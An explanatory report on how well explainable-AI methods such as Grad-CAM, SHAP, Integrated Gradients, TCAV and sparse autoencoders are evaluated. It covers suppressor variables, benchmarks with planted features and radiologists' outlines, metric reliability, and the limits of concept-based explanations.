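Suppose an airline wants to know the weight of a suitcase, but can only weigh passengers while they are holding their suitcases. Let x1 be the weight of the passenger and suitcase together, and x2 the weight of the passenger alone. The obvious model is

f(x1, x2) = x1 − x2

and it is always right. In the terms of signal processing, x1 is signal plus noise and x2 is the noise alone.

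Passengers weigh 60 or 70 kg, suitcases weigh 10 or 20 kg, and all four combinations are equally common. A passenger's weight is therefore unrelated to the suitcase's, since half of the lighter passengers and half of the heavier ones have a heavy suitcase. But if the scale shows 80 kg, the passenger could weigh 60 kg with a 20 kg suitcase or 70 kg with a 10 kg suitcase, and the model needs x2, the suitcase's weight, to tell these cases apart. Statisticians call a feature like x2 a suppressor variable. It has no association with the outcome by itself, but it improves predictions by cancelling noise in another feature.

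Now take a 60 kg passenger with a 20 kg suitcase, and use the average passenger as the reference, with x1 = 80, x2 = 65 and an output of 15. Integrated Gradients gives

x1: 80 − 80 = 0
x2: −(60 − 65) = +5

The output is 5 above the average, and all the credit for that difference goes to the passenger's own weight. SHAP gives the same result if it treats the features as independent. Under its original definition, SHAP gives 2.5 to each feature, including the suppressor.

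This describes the model correctly. The combined weight was exactly average, and the low passenger weight pushed the prediction up. But a manager who saw this explanation might start inspecting lighter passengers to find heavy suitcases, and would find no more than by choosing at random. A passenger might also wrongly conclude that gaining 5 kg would lower the prediction. The gain would raise x1 and x2 equally, so neither the prediction nor the suitcase's weight would change. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) makes this point about counterfactual explanations, which list input changes that would reverse a decision. They can include suppressors, and manipulating those has no effect on the real outcome.

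Suppressors can mislead experts too. Someone who knows that body weight has nothing to do with luggage may suspect the model of relying on a spurious correlation. They may then reject a perfect model, or make it worse by retraining it without x2.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived formulas for how popular explanation methods behave on a two-feature problem of this kind. Most of the methods gave the suppressor a non-zero attribution. An earlier simulation, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), found the same for methods including SHAP, LIME and LRP. The same paper acknowledges that it is hard to estimate how often this affects real applications. The frequency probably varies a lot between fields.

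### Shapes on a noisy background

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) built the image benchmark *XAI-TRIS* around suppressors. They hid Tetris-like T-shaped and L-shaped blocks in 64-by-64-pixel images and trained networks to classify the images by shape. In the simplest of four tasks, each shape has a fixed position, while in another its position and rotation vary between images. The background is random noise, smoothed noise or a photograph. Clark and colleagues count only the shapes' pixels as important, because only those pixels are statistically related to the label.

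Smoothing makes neighbouring background pixels resemble one another, which creates suppressors, or pixels that help a network remove noise from other pixels. A pixel on the edge of a shape contains shape plus noise, and a pixel just outside it contains nearly the same noise alone. A network can subtract the second from the first to isolate the shape. In ordinary photographs, a patch of background may similarly reveal the lighting and help a network correct an object's brightness.

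Clark and colleagues tested 16 explanation methods on three kinds of model, all at least 80% accurate. Most methods scored worse with smoothed noise than with plain noise. In the task with moving shapes and smoothed noise, a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the model, beat nearly all the methods. The gap may be smaller in practice, because the shapes had to be very conspicuous for the networks to reach 80% accuracy, which also made them easy for an edge detector to find. No method was consistently best, and two equally accurate networks could produce very different explanation maps.

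Despite these results, the methods may have described the networks accurately. If a network subtracts the background, a faithful map has to highlight the background, and it will score poorly on XAI-TRIS. Clark and colleagues accept this because they think users usually expect an explanation to identify features that are truly related to the outcome. That expectation is reasonable for a biologist searching for the genes behind a disease, and XAI-TRIS is a good test for that purpose. An engineer who wants to know what the network does needs a different test. A single map could serve both people only if it also distinguished features that predict the outcome from features that only cancel noise.

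### Radiologists' outlines

For medical images, researchers usually take the right answer from doctors. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, tested seven explanation methods on ten findings, such as an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, or a pacemaker or other device. Two radiologists outlined each finding, and their outlines served as the right answer. A separate group of radiologists outlined the same findings so that the methods could be compared with human performance.

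Saporta and colleagues used two localisation measures. Overlap is again the shared area divided by the combined area. The hit rate is the share of maps whose brightest point falls inside the reference outline, a test also known as the pointing game. The two measures can give conflicting results, as in one of their examples, where the overlap was only 0.078 but the brightest point fell inside the outline.

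Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods. On average, its overlap was 26.6% worse than that of the second group of radiologists, and its hit rate was 29.4% worse. The gap in overlap was widest for lung lesions, at 76.2%. But Grad-CAM's overlap was better than the radiologists' for two findings, including consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), where it was 56.1% better. Doctors don't always agree on where a finding begins and ends, so even the human standard is uncertain.

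The result for support devices is especially odd, because the network detected them almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.969, but only 36% of the maps hit the device. Perhaps Grad-CAM's map was too coarse for thin wires and tubes. The Decoder's *Clinical AI* reports that the team suspected the problem came from stretching maps of 14 by 14 cells to fit images of about 2,000 by 2,000 pixels. Or the network may have recognised patients with devices partly by other signs. Saporta and colleagues concede that it is difficult to know whether the network or the explanation method is at fault.

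A localisation score cannot settle whether a map is faithful to the network, because the radiologist's outline marks the disease and not what the network uses. Suppose a network detects collapsed lungs from the tube that doctors insert to treat them. A faithful map would highlight the tube and miss the outline of the collapsed lung, so it would score poorly even though the fault is in the model. An unfaithful method that always highlighted the lungs would score better and hide the fault. Agreement with an expert therefore shows that an explanation is plausible. It is evidence of faithfulness only if there is independent reason to think that the network uses what the expert uses. Kim and colleagues describe such evaluations as confounding the correctness of the explanation with that of the model.

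Researchers still make this mistake. *Browser-Based Multi-Cancer Classification Framework Using Depthwise Separable Convolutions for Precision Diagnostics* presents Grad-CAM maps of tissue images as "compelling evidence" that its model had learned real signs of disease, but the average overlap between the maps and the experts' outlines was 0.08. An overlap that low gives the claim very little support, and even a high overlap would not have proved it.

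### Can a heatmap reveal a wrong diagnosis?

Plausibility might still be useful if wrong outputs came with implausible maps. A hospital could then use the maps as a warning, whether or not they were faithful. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested this idea in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on X-rays from one American hospital. They then examined 303,768 decisions by each model on X-rays from that hospital, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each decision was whether one finding was present in one X-ray.

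A new hospital has no outlines to compare the maps with, so Chapagai and colleagues used a measure that a computer can calculate for any X-ray:

enrichment = share of the attribution inside the chest / share of the image that the chest covers

If the chest covers 60% of the image and contains 90% of the attribution, the enrichment is 1.5. A map spread evenly over the whole image has an enrichment of 1.

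Between 47% and 66% of the findings the models reported were false alarms, depending on the model and hospital. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether enrichment could tell false alarms from correct reports, and compared it with the model's confidence, measured by how far the model's output was above the threshold for reporting a finding. The table gives AUCs (0.5 is chance) for the convolutional network with Grad-CAM.

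| | Training hospital | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment of the map | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Model's confidence | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |

Confidence was modestly useful for identifying the model's errors at every site, while the map was useful only in Hanoi. Chapagai and colleagues also built an error detector from the model's confidence and from how well its outputs agreed for an X-ray and the mirror image of that X-ray. They set up the detector at the training hospital, with and without enrichment. Adding enrichment changed its AUC by +0.002 at the training hospital, −0.009 at Stanford and −0.023 in Hanoi. For the vision transformer, the changes were all below 0.005. The confidence intervals rule out a gain of more than 0.011 for either model at any site.

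The detector got worse in Hanoi because the relationship between map concentration and errors had reversed. At the training hospital, reports with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong once the detector had taken confidence into account, but in Hanoi they were more often right. LIME and SHAP maps changed in the same direction, so Grad-CAM was not the cause. Chapagai and colleagues think much of the reversal came from a different mix of findings, because enrichment was close to chance within individual findings at both sites. The labels also differed. Software had extracted the training hospital's labels from written reports, and some of the "false alarms" there may have been real findings that the reports left out.

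In Hanoi, 56.6% of the convolutional network's reports were false alarms. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence lowered this to 42.1%, compared with 50.3% for the half with the highest enrichment. At the training hospital, selecting by enrichment was slightly worse than keeping every report.

A false alarm usually comes from something in the chest that resembles disease, so its map looks as sensible as the map for a correct report. Grad-CAM also can't be expected to provide an independent check on this network's predictions. Before the software removes negative values, the cells of the map add up to the class score, apart from a constant and a scaling factor, so the map shows where the evidence is but adds none that the score doesn't already include.

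Chapagai and colleagues also checked that the maps changed when they randomised the networks' last layers, so their negative result doesn't come from maps that don't depend on what the models learned. The weaker point is enrichment, a crude measure of plausibility. Over 97% of the convolutional network's maps were more concentrated on the chest than an even spread, so there was little for the measure to detect. Checking whether the map fell on the correct part of the lung might work better, although a hospital would need some way to know which part was correct. The error test does show that a sensible-looking heatmap is a poor reason to believe a particular diagnosis, but it can't show what doctors would do with the maps, because no radiologists took part.

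### Do results from planted tasks carry over?

Letters, boxes and handwritten molecules are very different from hospital X-rays. Kim and colleagues argue that their results are roughly an upper bound on how well a method will do in practice. As evidence, they replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums and kept the letters, boxes and rules the same. Every method's worst-case score was then far below one half, even under the simple rules. It therefore seems unwise to trust a method to find tumours if it can't find a white box on a black background.

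That is a good reason for caution, but it isn't a proof. WOMBAT shows that the gradient can score an AUC of 0.972 on one network and 0.500 on another that makes the same decisions. So a method can fail on a planted task because of how that network computes its answer, and a trained network may compute its answer differently. Rankings don't carry over reliably either. The gradient was among the worst methods on Kim and colleagues' images and the best on Miró-Nicolau and colleagues' table.

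Planted tasks are also simple, and better backgrounds can't fix that. The rules for the letters and boxes involve at most three separate objects, and the simple ones involve only one. A network that reads X-rays may combine hundreds of faint differences in texture, so there might be no short list of regions that counts as the right answer. A benchmark with planted objects can't test how well a method describes a network like that.

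A failure on a planted task shows that the method can mislead, while a success shows only that it works when the rule is simple and the features are distinct. If the network's weights are known, they often reveal the mechanism behind a failure, which developers can then look for elsewhere. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* recommends simulations with realistic data from the relevant field. A hospital could do this by adding a small mark to some of its own X-rays, making the label depend on the mark, and retraining its own type of network. If the explanation maps don't highlight the mark, the hospital has good reason not to rely on them to find shortcuts. Maps that do highlight it may still miss a shortcut that is fainter or spread over the whole image.

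## Which methods do the large comparisons favour, and can their scores be relied on?

A hospital without time to plant marks in its own X-rays might look up which explanation method does best in published comparisons. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) presents one of the largest, a benchmark called LATEC. It covers 17 methods and 20 metrics, of which 11 measure faithfulness, 6 robustness and 3 complexity (how few features an explanation concentrates on). The data are flat images, three-dimensional scans and point clouds, which represent an object as points in space. For each type of data, the researchers used three datasets and three networks, one of them a transformer. Some methods don't work on every network, which leaves 7,560 combinations of method, metric, dataset and network, each scored on 50 inputs.

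When metrics conflict, LATEC does not pick one of them. It ranks the methods as follows:

1. Put the scores on a common scale and take the median of the 50 for each combination.
2. Average the medians over the datasets and networks for one type of data.
3. Rank the methods on each metric separately.
4. For each criterion, report a method's average place and the standard deviation of its places, which shows how much the metrics disagree about it.

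### The winner, and where it doesn't win

Klein and colleagues recommend starting with Expected Gradients, which works like Integrated Gradients but averages over many reference inputs instead of using one. The table shows the average ranks of this method and seven others. The middle rank is 9 for the 17 methods compared on images and 7.5 for the 14 compared on point clouds.

| Method (low is better) | Images: faithfulness | Images: robustness | Images: complexity | Point clouds: faithfulness | Point clouds: robustness |
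|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Gradients | 5.9 | 4.2 | 17.0 | 8.0 | 7.5 |
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 4.8 | 7.7 | 7.0 | 8.2 | 7.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 7.5 | 8.3 | 3.0 | 7.5 | 7.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 8.0 | 6.5 | 12.0 | not tested | not tested |
| Occlusion | 9.3 | 9.0 | 10.0 | 8.5 | 10.5 |
| Gradient | 10.7 | 5.5 | 12.3 | 7.9 | 6.7 |
| Kernel SHAP | 14.3 | 14.5 | 14.3 | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| LIME | 14.7 | 14.5 | 6.7 | 5.2 | 13.2 |

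On images, Expected Gradients ranked first for robustness and second for faithfulness. On point clouds it ranked in the middle, and it came last of the 11 methods for faithfulness on the two point-cloud networks that aren't transformers. Klein and colleagues describe it as consistently among the top methods, which is true for images and scans but not for point clouds.

Grad-CAM's last place for complexity on images matters less, because the complexity metrics treat every pixel separately and so rate one compact blob as more complex than a few scattered specks. Klein and colleagues doubt that people would agree, and advise caution with these results.

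The poor results for LIME and Kernel SHAP on images are also hard to interpret, because LATEC ran both with only ten altered copies per image. It divided images into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so an image of 224 by 224 has 196 patches, and ten copies are too few to determine a coefficient for each. A benchmark mentioned earlier used 5,000 copies for LIME. On point clouds, LATEC again used ten copies and treated each of about 1,000 points as a separate feature, yet LIME came first for faithfulness. Such a poorly determined explanation is unlikely to be the most faithful one, so this result is a reason to doubt the metrics.

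LATEC also compares the methods only with one another, with no random map or edge detector as a baseline, so a method could come first and still be worse than chance. Hooker and colleagues found that several common methods did worse than a random ranking of pixels.

### What an average place can hide

The following table is invented. It shows four methods ranked by one metric that removes single pixels and another that removes large regions.

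| Method (invented data) | Pixel metric | Region metric | Average place | Standard deviation | Average after adding a second pixel metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| D | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.7 |

The two metrics rank the four methods in opposite orders, so all four have the same average rank. The standard deviation shows that the metrics disagree about A and B, but not that A does well with pixels and B with regions. The last column includes a second pixel metric, which ranks the methods exactly as the first does. This puts A first overall, even though the second pixel metric adds no new information.

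Methods' ranks also vary by metric in LATEC. Occlusion had a middling average rank of 9.3 for faithfulness on images, but it came 3rd on a metric that removes whole patches and 15th on deletion, which removes pixels. Klein and colleagues explain that the patch metric does almost the same thing as occlusion. An attention-based version of layer-wise relevance propagation averaged 7.5, the same as Integrated Gradients, but it came first on three metrics and 16th or 17th on three others.

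To measure how much the metrics conflict, Klein and colleagues tested whether a method's ranks under different metrics varied less than random ranks would. For faithfulness metrics on images, they did in only 44% of cases on average, ranging from 0% for occlusion to 100% for Expected Gradients. For complexity metrics, the figure was 100% for every method. Klein and colleagues trust these metrics least, however, so agreement between metrics can reflect a shared flaw.

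The averages for three-dimensional scans include three faithfulness metrics, out of 11, that rank all 17 methods in exactly the same order, which is mostly the order in which the results table lists them. These metrics probably gave every method the same score, or no score, and the software ranked the methods anyway. If we average only the other eight metrics, DeepLIFT rises from fifth to first and the attention-based method falls from second to ninth. Expected Gradients rises from fourth to second, so the main recommendation still holds, but readers could not have noticed the fault from the averages alone.

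### Do rankings carry over to other networks and datasets?

Klein and colleagues conclude that rankings usually carry over across datasets and networks when the type of data stays the same, but they name Grad-CAM and its relatives as an exception. On images, Grad-CAM ranked 3rd of 14 for faithfulness on convolutional networks but between 9th and 10th of 17 on transformers. Expected Gradients ranked first on both.

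Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, are more pessimistic. They tested 13 methods on one convolutional network and seven transformers of different designs, using the same 1,000 photographs. For each network, they ranked the methods by how often a map's brightest point fell inside a box around the object. The rank correlation between two networks averaged only 0.35, and it was 0.17 between the convolutional network and EfficientViT-B2, a transformer with a simplified form of attention.

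Grad-CAM's scores varied widely between networks. It hit the box in 98% of images on the convolutional network but in only 55% on EfficientViT-B2, where a random point would have hit it in about 61%. The box test is also too easy. On three transformers Grad-CAM scored 100%, yet only 51% to 60% of its attribution fell on the object itself. By this stricter measure, VarGrad equalled or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks.

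The two benchmarks don't directly contradict each other. LATEC leaves out localisation and tests only one transformer per type of data, and its averaging over many metrics smooths out differences. Nishankar and colleagues acknowledge that their networks differ in both size and design, so they can't attribute every change to design. But a hospital using an unusual transformer can't assume that a ranking from a standard convolutional network applies to its model.

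Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024) compared methods on eight image datasets in *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain* and found that results also vary between datasets. One comparison was between DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP (another name for DeepLIFT SHAP), which repeats the DeepLIFT calculation for many reference inputs and so takes longer. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP did better on 60% to 80% of the images by most metrics. On handwritten digits, DeepLIFT did better on most images by almost all metrics. The networks also differed between datasets, so the dataset may not be the only cause. Either way, DeepSHAP's extra running time is worthwhile on ImageNet but not on the handwritten digits.

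### Testing the metrics

Psychologists often have to judge a test without knowing the right answers, for example when they measure personality. They ask first whether the test is reliable, meaning that it gives consistent results, and then whether it is valid, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to. Tomsett and colleagues applied this approach to saliency metrics in 2020, and later studies have extended it. They check three kinds of consistency:

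- **Between images:** does a metric rank the methods in the same order on every image?
- **Between metrics:** for a given method, do two metrics give good scores to the same images?
- **Between methods:** does a metric find the same images hard to explain, whichever method is used?

The usual measure of consistency between images is Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

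α measures how closely the rankings agree. It is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for random ones, and 0.5 if they disagree half as much as random rankings would. Gevaert and colleagues found low α values for most metrics, and no faithfulness metric was the most consistent on every dataset. When α is low, a ranking based on a few images may change with the next few, and even a reliable average ranking can be wrong for a particular image.

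Gevaert and colleagues also found low correlations between most metrics. Versions of the same metric with different replacement values agreed better, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.87 for deletion on ImageNet. These correlations were calculated across images, not methods, so two versions can agree on which images have good explanations and still disagree on which method is best. The result is therefore compatible with Picard and colleagues' finding that the replacement value changes the ranking of methods. Gevaert and colleagues also removed at most 15% of the pixels, so their altered images stayed closer to normal.

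Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, checked the consistency of metrics based on mosaics. Each mosaic combines two pictures of a target class, such as tabby cats, with two pictures of other classes. One metric, precision, is the share of the positive attribution that falls on the target pictures. For the larger of their two networks, consistency (α) was 0.88 when the classes were cats and sports cars and 0.71 for mosaics from all of ImageNet, while for the smaller network it was always below 0.6. A metric's reliability therefore depends on the model and the task, so a test on one network may not hold for another.

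The methods mostly disagreed about which mosaics were hard. They agreed most on two similar breeds of mountain dog, where they all did badly. Fresz and colleagues treat agreement between methods as desirable, but this seems too strict because Occlusion and Integrated Gradients compute different things, so an image can be hard for one and easy for the other.

A reliable metric can still be invalid. Fresz and colleagues point out that a map consisting of a single pixel would get perfect scores from their metrics, as long as the pixel was in the right picture. Such maps would score perfectly on every mosaic, so the metrics would be consistent even though the explanations were useless.

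MetaQuantus, a tool published in 2023, tests metrics by disturbing the input or the network's weights. A minor disturbance leaves the predicted class unchanged, so a good metric should give nearly the same scores and rank the methods in the same order. A major disturbance changes the prediction, so the scores should change too. For each disturbance, MetaQuantus makes two comparisons, one of a single method's scores and one between methods. The metric's rating is the average of the four results, with 1 as the best. Hedström and colleagues used this scale to rate their revised randomisation tests.

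This test is stricter than consistency alone, because a metric that always returned the same number would fail it. But a metric could respond correctly to both disturbances and still score compact maps above scattered ones, as ROAR does. Researchers can detect this bias with known-answer benchmarks by checking whether the metric scores a correct explanation above a deliberately wrong one.

### The same library with different settings

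Quantus, a widely used software library, implements many of these metrics with a common interface, so researchers don't have to write their own versions, which might differ in small ways. But the user still decides what replaces a removed pixel, how many pixels to remove at a time, how many times to repeat the test, and whether to keep the signs of the attributions.

How a comparison treats negative attributions can also change the ranking of features. Nishankar and colleagues took absolute values, while Klein and colleagues kept only positive attributions. If three features have attributions of 0.6, −0.5 and 0.1, the feature with −0.5 ranks second when taking absolute values and last when keeping only positive ones.

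The number of repetitions also matters. To calculate faithfulness correlation, Nishankar and colleagues replaced 224 random pixels at a time, under half a percent of the image. To save computing time, they did this 20 times per image instead of the Quantus default of 100. The scores of single images had a standard deviation of 0.22 to 0.25. This is about as much scatter as chance alone would produce, since a correlation calculated from 20 pairs would have a standard deviation of 1/√19, or about 0.23, if the attributions had no relationship to the drops in output.

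Averaging over 1,000 images should remove most of that noise, but the methods' averages still lay between −0.07 and 0.09, and the methods did not rank consistently across the eight networks (p = 0.57). Nishankar and colleagues rightly limit this conclusion to the settings they used, since the metric might distinguish the methods with more repetitions or larger sets of pixels.

Settings outside the library can matter even more. When Nishankar and colleagues reran Grad-CAM on one transformer with different code and another target layer, its average sensitivity to small changes in the image fell from 1.94 to 0.27. For the related Grad-CAM++, the average was 18.1 but the median was 2.0, because a few images had very high values, up to 523. A benchmark that reports averages would rank this method very differently from one that reports medians.

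### How researchers and practitioners evaluate methods

In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 77% proposed new methods, 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness and 11% included user studies. The percentages are approximate because a language model classified the papers, and its answers matched the researchers' on 22 of 25 spot checks. Only 18% of the papers concerned attributions or saliency maps, and the survey left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

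Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Attribution was the most common type, used by 70.6%, but respondents named 16 different techniques. More had chosen a method because it was easy to implement (52.9%) or popular (47.1%) than because rigorous research supported it (29.4%).

To check the results, 44.1% of respondents compared explanations with expert knowledge, which tests plausibility, and 35.3% used quantitative metrics, while 23.5% either did not evaluate faithfulness or assumed it. When asked about difficulties, 44.1% said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Yet 76.5% found the methods at least moderately helpful. The sample is small and probably over-represents people who like these tools, but it suggests that many users rely on explanations they can't check. These users would find a published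 ranking especially attractive.

### What a ranking needs before it can guide a choice

Most of the 18 earlier studies that Klein and colleagues reviewed used one to three metrics. With so few, a developer could choose the metrics that make a favoured method win. LATEC's results for images show how easy this would be. Each row below uses only three of its 11 faithfulness metrics.

| Metrics reported | Winner | Its places |
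|---|---|---|
| Pixel flipping, region perturbation, ROAD | Attention-based relevance propagation | 1, 1, 1 |
| Faithfulness correlation, faithfulness estimate, pixel flipping | Guided backpropagation | 1, 1, 2 |
| Region perturbation, IROF, infidelity | Score-CAM | 2, 1, 2 |
| Faithfulness estimate, monotonicity correlation, insertion | Expected Gradients | 2, 2, 1 |

All four selections would look respectable in a paper, and one of them favours guided backpropagation, which failed Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test.

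A developer could also test Grad-CAM only on networks where it works well, run a competitor such as LIME with ten copies, or keep adjusting a metric until their own method came first. Klein and colleagues did adjust metrics whose scores barely separated the methods, but they guarded against this bias by stopping before they analysed the rankings.

A benchmark therefore needs to report the following:

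- **The question.** A metric that removes regions suits someone who wants to know which region mattered, and the benchmark should say so before it names a winner.
- **All the results.** The researchers should fix the metrics, networks and settings in advance, and publish each metric's ranking next to the average. Ties and failed calculations should be visible.
- **The settings of every method.** These include the number of samples, the reference input and the layer, with similar effort spent on tuning each method.
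- **Simple competitors.** Gevaert and colleagues compare each method with random attributions, and suggest an edge detector as a tougher alternative.
- **The size of the differences.** The share of images on which one method beats another is more useful than a place in a ranking. If it is 52%, the cheaper method is usually the better choice.
- **Evidence about the metrics.** This means their consistency on the networks tested, and at least one check against a known answer.

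Even a complete report covers only the networks and data in it, so Gevaert and colleagues recommend that users run a small benchmark of their own. Users would first choose a few metrics in a pilot study, then discard the methods that fail the randomisation test, compare the rest with a baseline, and compare the best in pairs. A hospital could do this with a few hundred of its own X-rays and the network it plans to use.

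## Do explanations in terms of concepts remove the ambiguity?

Even the best attribution method in a benchmark only shows how much each pixel, region or word counted. As a remedy, Holmberg suggested connecting a network's internal workings to concepts that people understand, such as "ear" or "striped", and pointed to two lines of research, one on making a network learn chosen concepts and one on extracting concepts from a trained network. Researchers use sparse autoencoders, a newer approach, to look for concepts that nobody has chosen in advance. All three approaches can show what a network responds to, not only where, but they also make it less certain what a concept's name stands for.

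### Concept activation vectors

Been Kim's team introduced concept activation vectors in 2018, together with a test called TCAV. Suppose someone wants to know whether stripes matter to a classifier's score for "zebra". As Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) explain in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, the test works like this:

1. Collect images that show stripes, and random images for contrast.
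2. Run all of them through the network and record the activations, the numbers that one chosen layer computes for each image.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector v is the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped images.
4. For each zebra photograph x, calculate how steeply the zebra score rises in that direction:

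S(x) = ∇g(h(x)) · v

where h(x) is the list of activations and g is the zebra score as a function of them.

5. Report the share of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive.

A result near 1 means that stripes usually raise the score, and a result near 0.5 means that they have no consistent effect. The heatmap of the Komodo dragon's tail left open whether "curved shape" or "scaly texture" raised the score for "sidewinder". An engineer could test this with a set of images for each concept.

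Yeh and colleagues describe an experiment in which 50 people had to work out whether a classifier relied on the object in a picture or on a caption printed below it. Only 52% got it right from saliency maps, about the rate expected from guessing, while almost everyone did with TCAV. The comparison favours TCAV, though, because the researchers had already chosen "object" and "caption" as the concepts to test, and someone who hadn't thought of the caption would not have tested it.

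The score also ignores the size of an effect and treats a zero slope the same as a negative slope. If the layer's two activations were the ear and tail signals of the earlier dog detector, every picture with both would have a slope of 0. The TCAV score for "ear" over those pictures would be 0, the same as for a concept that counts against "dog".

### The choice of examples

The vector depends on the random images in step 1. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, drew random examples repeatedly and found that the vector's variance falls roughly in proportion to 1/N for images, text and tables, where N is the number of random examples. But in most settings the variance of the TCAV score soon stopped falling, so a user might still get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next.

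The cause is the yes-or-no vote in step 5. Suppose the zebra score depends only on the second of two activations, so its slope is (0, 1) for every photograph. If one run estimates the vector for "dotted" as (1, 0.01) and another as (1, −0.01), the slopes in these directions are 0.01 and −0.01, and the TCAV scores are 1 and 0. If the estimates were ten times as precise, the slopes would shrink to 0.001 and −0.001, but the scores would still be 1 and 0.

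Wenkmann and Garreau recommend averaging several runs with a modest number of examples each. In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) instead replace each vote with Φ(αS), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and α sets how sharply the vote changes around zero. With α = 10, the two runs give 0.54 and 0.46, and the more precise pair gives 0.504 and 0.496. They prove, under a simplified statistical model, that one vector computed from all the examples can match the average of many runs with no more variance.

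Both repairs make the score easier to reproduce, but neither shows whether the vector represents stripes. If most of the striped images are black and white, the vector may partly represent that contrast. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) found that vectors can mix related concepts, depend on where in the image the concept appears, and lead to conflicting conclusions in different layers. Other research that Wenkmann and Garreau cite found that two sets of examples of the same concept can produce quite different vectors. A report of a TCAV score therefore needs to include the example images and the layer, just as a report of an Integrated Gradients map needs to include the reference input.

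### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of named concepts and then calculates its output from those alone. Developers choose the concepts, label the training data with them, and train the first part of the network to predict them. Yeh and colleagues note that such self-interpretable models can't explain a network that already exists. According to Schnoor and colleagues, later versions add a bottleneck to a trained network without retraining it.

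The design could help the loan applicant. If the bank's two concepts are "high card balance" and "unpaid bill", anyone with access to the last step can set them to each of the four combinations and read the output. This shows whether either flaw alone is enough for a refusal or both are needed, which the Shapley values (0.5, 0.5) did not show. The method works only if the concepts contain no information beyond what their names describe.

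Concept values may carry more information than the concept's name suggests, a problem called leakage. The first part of the network usually passes on a probability instead of a yes or no. Suppose that, for applicants with an unpaid bill, the network outputs 0.9 for "unpaid bill" if they are over 50 and 0.7 if they are younger. Both values round to "yes", so the concept looks perfectly accurate. If the last step refuses everyone above 0.8, it refuses only the older applicants, but the stated reason is still the unpaid bill. Training can produce this result unintentionally, because using age makes the network more accurate if age helps to predict the outcome.

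Passing on only "yes" or "no" for each concept would prevent this leakage, but it may make the model less accurate because the model could no longer use information that the named concepts leave out. A bank could also check for leakage by comparing applicants who have the same rounded concepts but get different outputs. The example illustrates how leakage works but doesn't show how common it is in trained models.

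Whether a list of concepts leaves much out is measurable. Yeh and colleagues describe a completeness score, which is different from the completeness of Integrated Gradients:

completeness = (accuracy from concepts alone − chance) / (accuracy of the model − chance)

If a model is right 90% of the time, predictions from the concepts alone can reach 70%, and chance is 50%, the completeness score is 0.5. Missing a single concept can reduce the score to 0. For example, if a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent coin flips is heads, knowing only one of the flips gives a completeness of 0.

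A high completeness score does not show that the concepts' names are right. The score treats each concept as a direction in the layer and uses the exact value of the activations along it. For a layer with 512 activations, 512 random directions will almost certainly determine every activation, so they score 1 whatever they are named. Completeness is more meaningful when there are few concepts and a set of random directions scores clearly lower.

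### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It rewrites a layer's activations h as a long list of features z, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations from that list:

z = σ(W h + b)
ĥ = W′z + b′

Here σ sets most of the features to zero, and training adjusts W, W′, b and b′ until ĥ is close to h. Each column of W′ is the direction that one feature adds to the activations. Researchers hope that each feature represents one concept, because single activations often do not.

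The features come without names, so software labels them. A language model reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and writes a description, such as "adverbs of frequency". A model then predicts from the description alone which other passages activate the feature, and its accuracy is the label's score. Nobody has to think of the concept beforehand, so the method could find the caption in Yeh and colleagues' experiment without anyone suggesting it. But the method raises new doubts about whether the features belong to the network or to one training run of the autoencoder, and about whether the labels mean anything.

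### Different seeds, different features

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in the random seed. They counted a feature as shared if its closest match in the other autoencoder pointed in a similar direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 is identical). By this measure, 42% of features were shared for a layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30% for the much larger Llama 3 8B. When they trained nine autoencoders on the small model with different seeds, about 35% of the features in one autoencoder appeared in none of the other eight.

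Features that appear only once can have convincing labels. The label "abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations" scored 0.865, but the feature's closest partner had a similarity of only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder offers a useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of the features the model uses.

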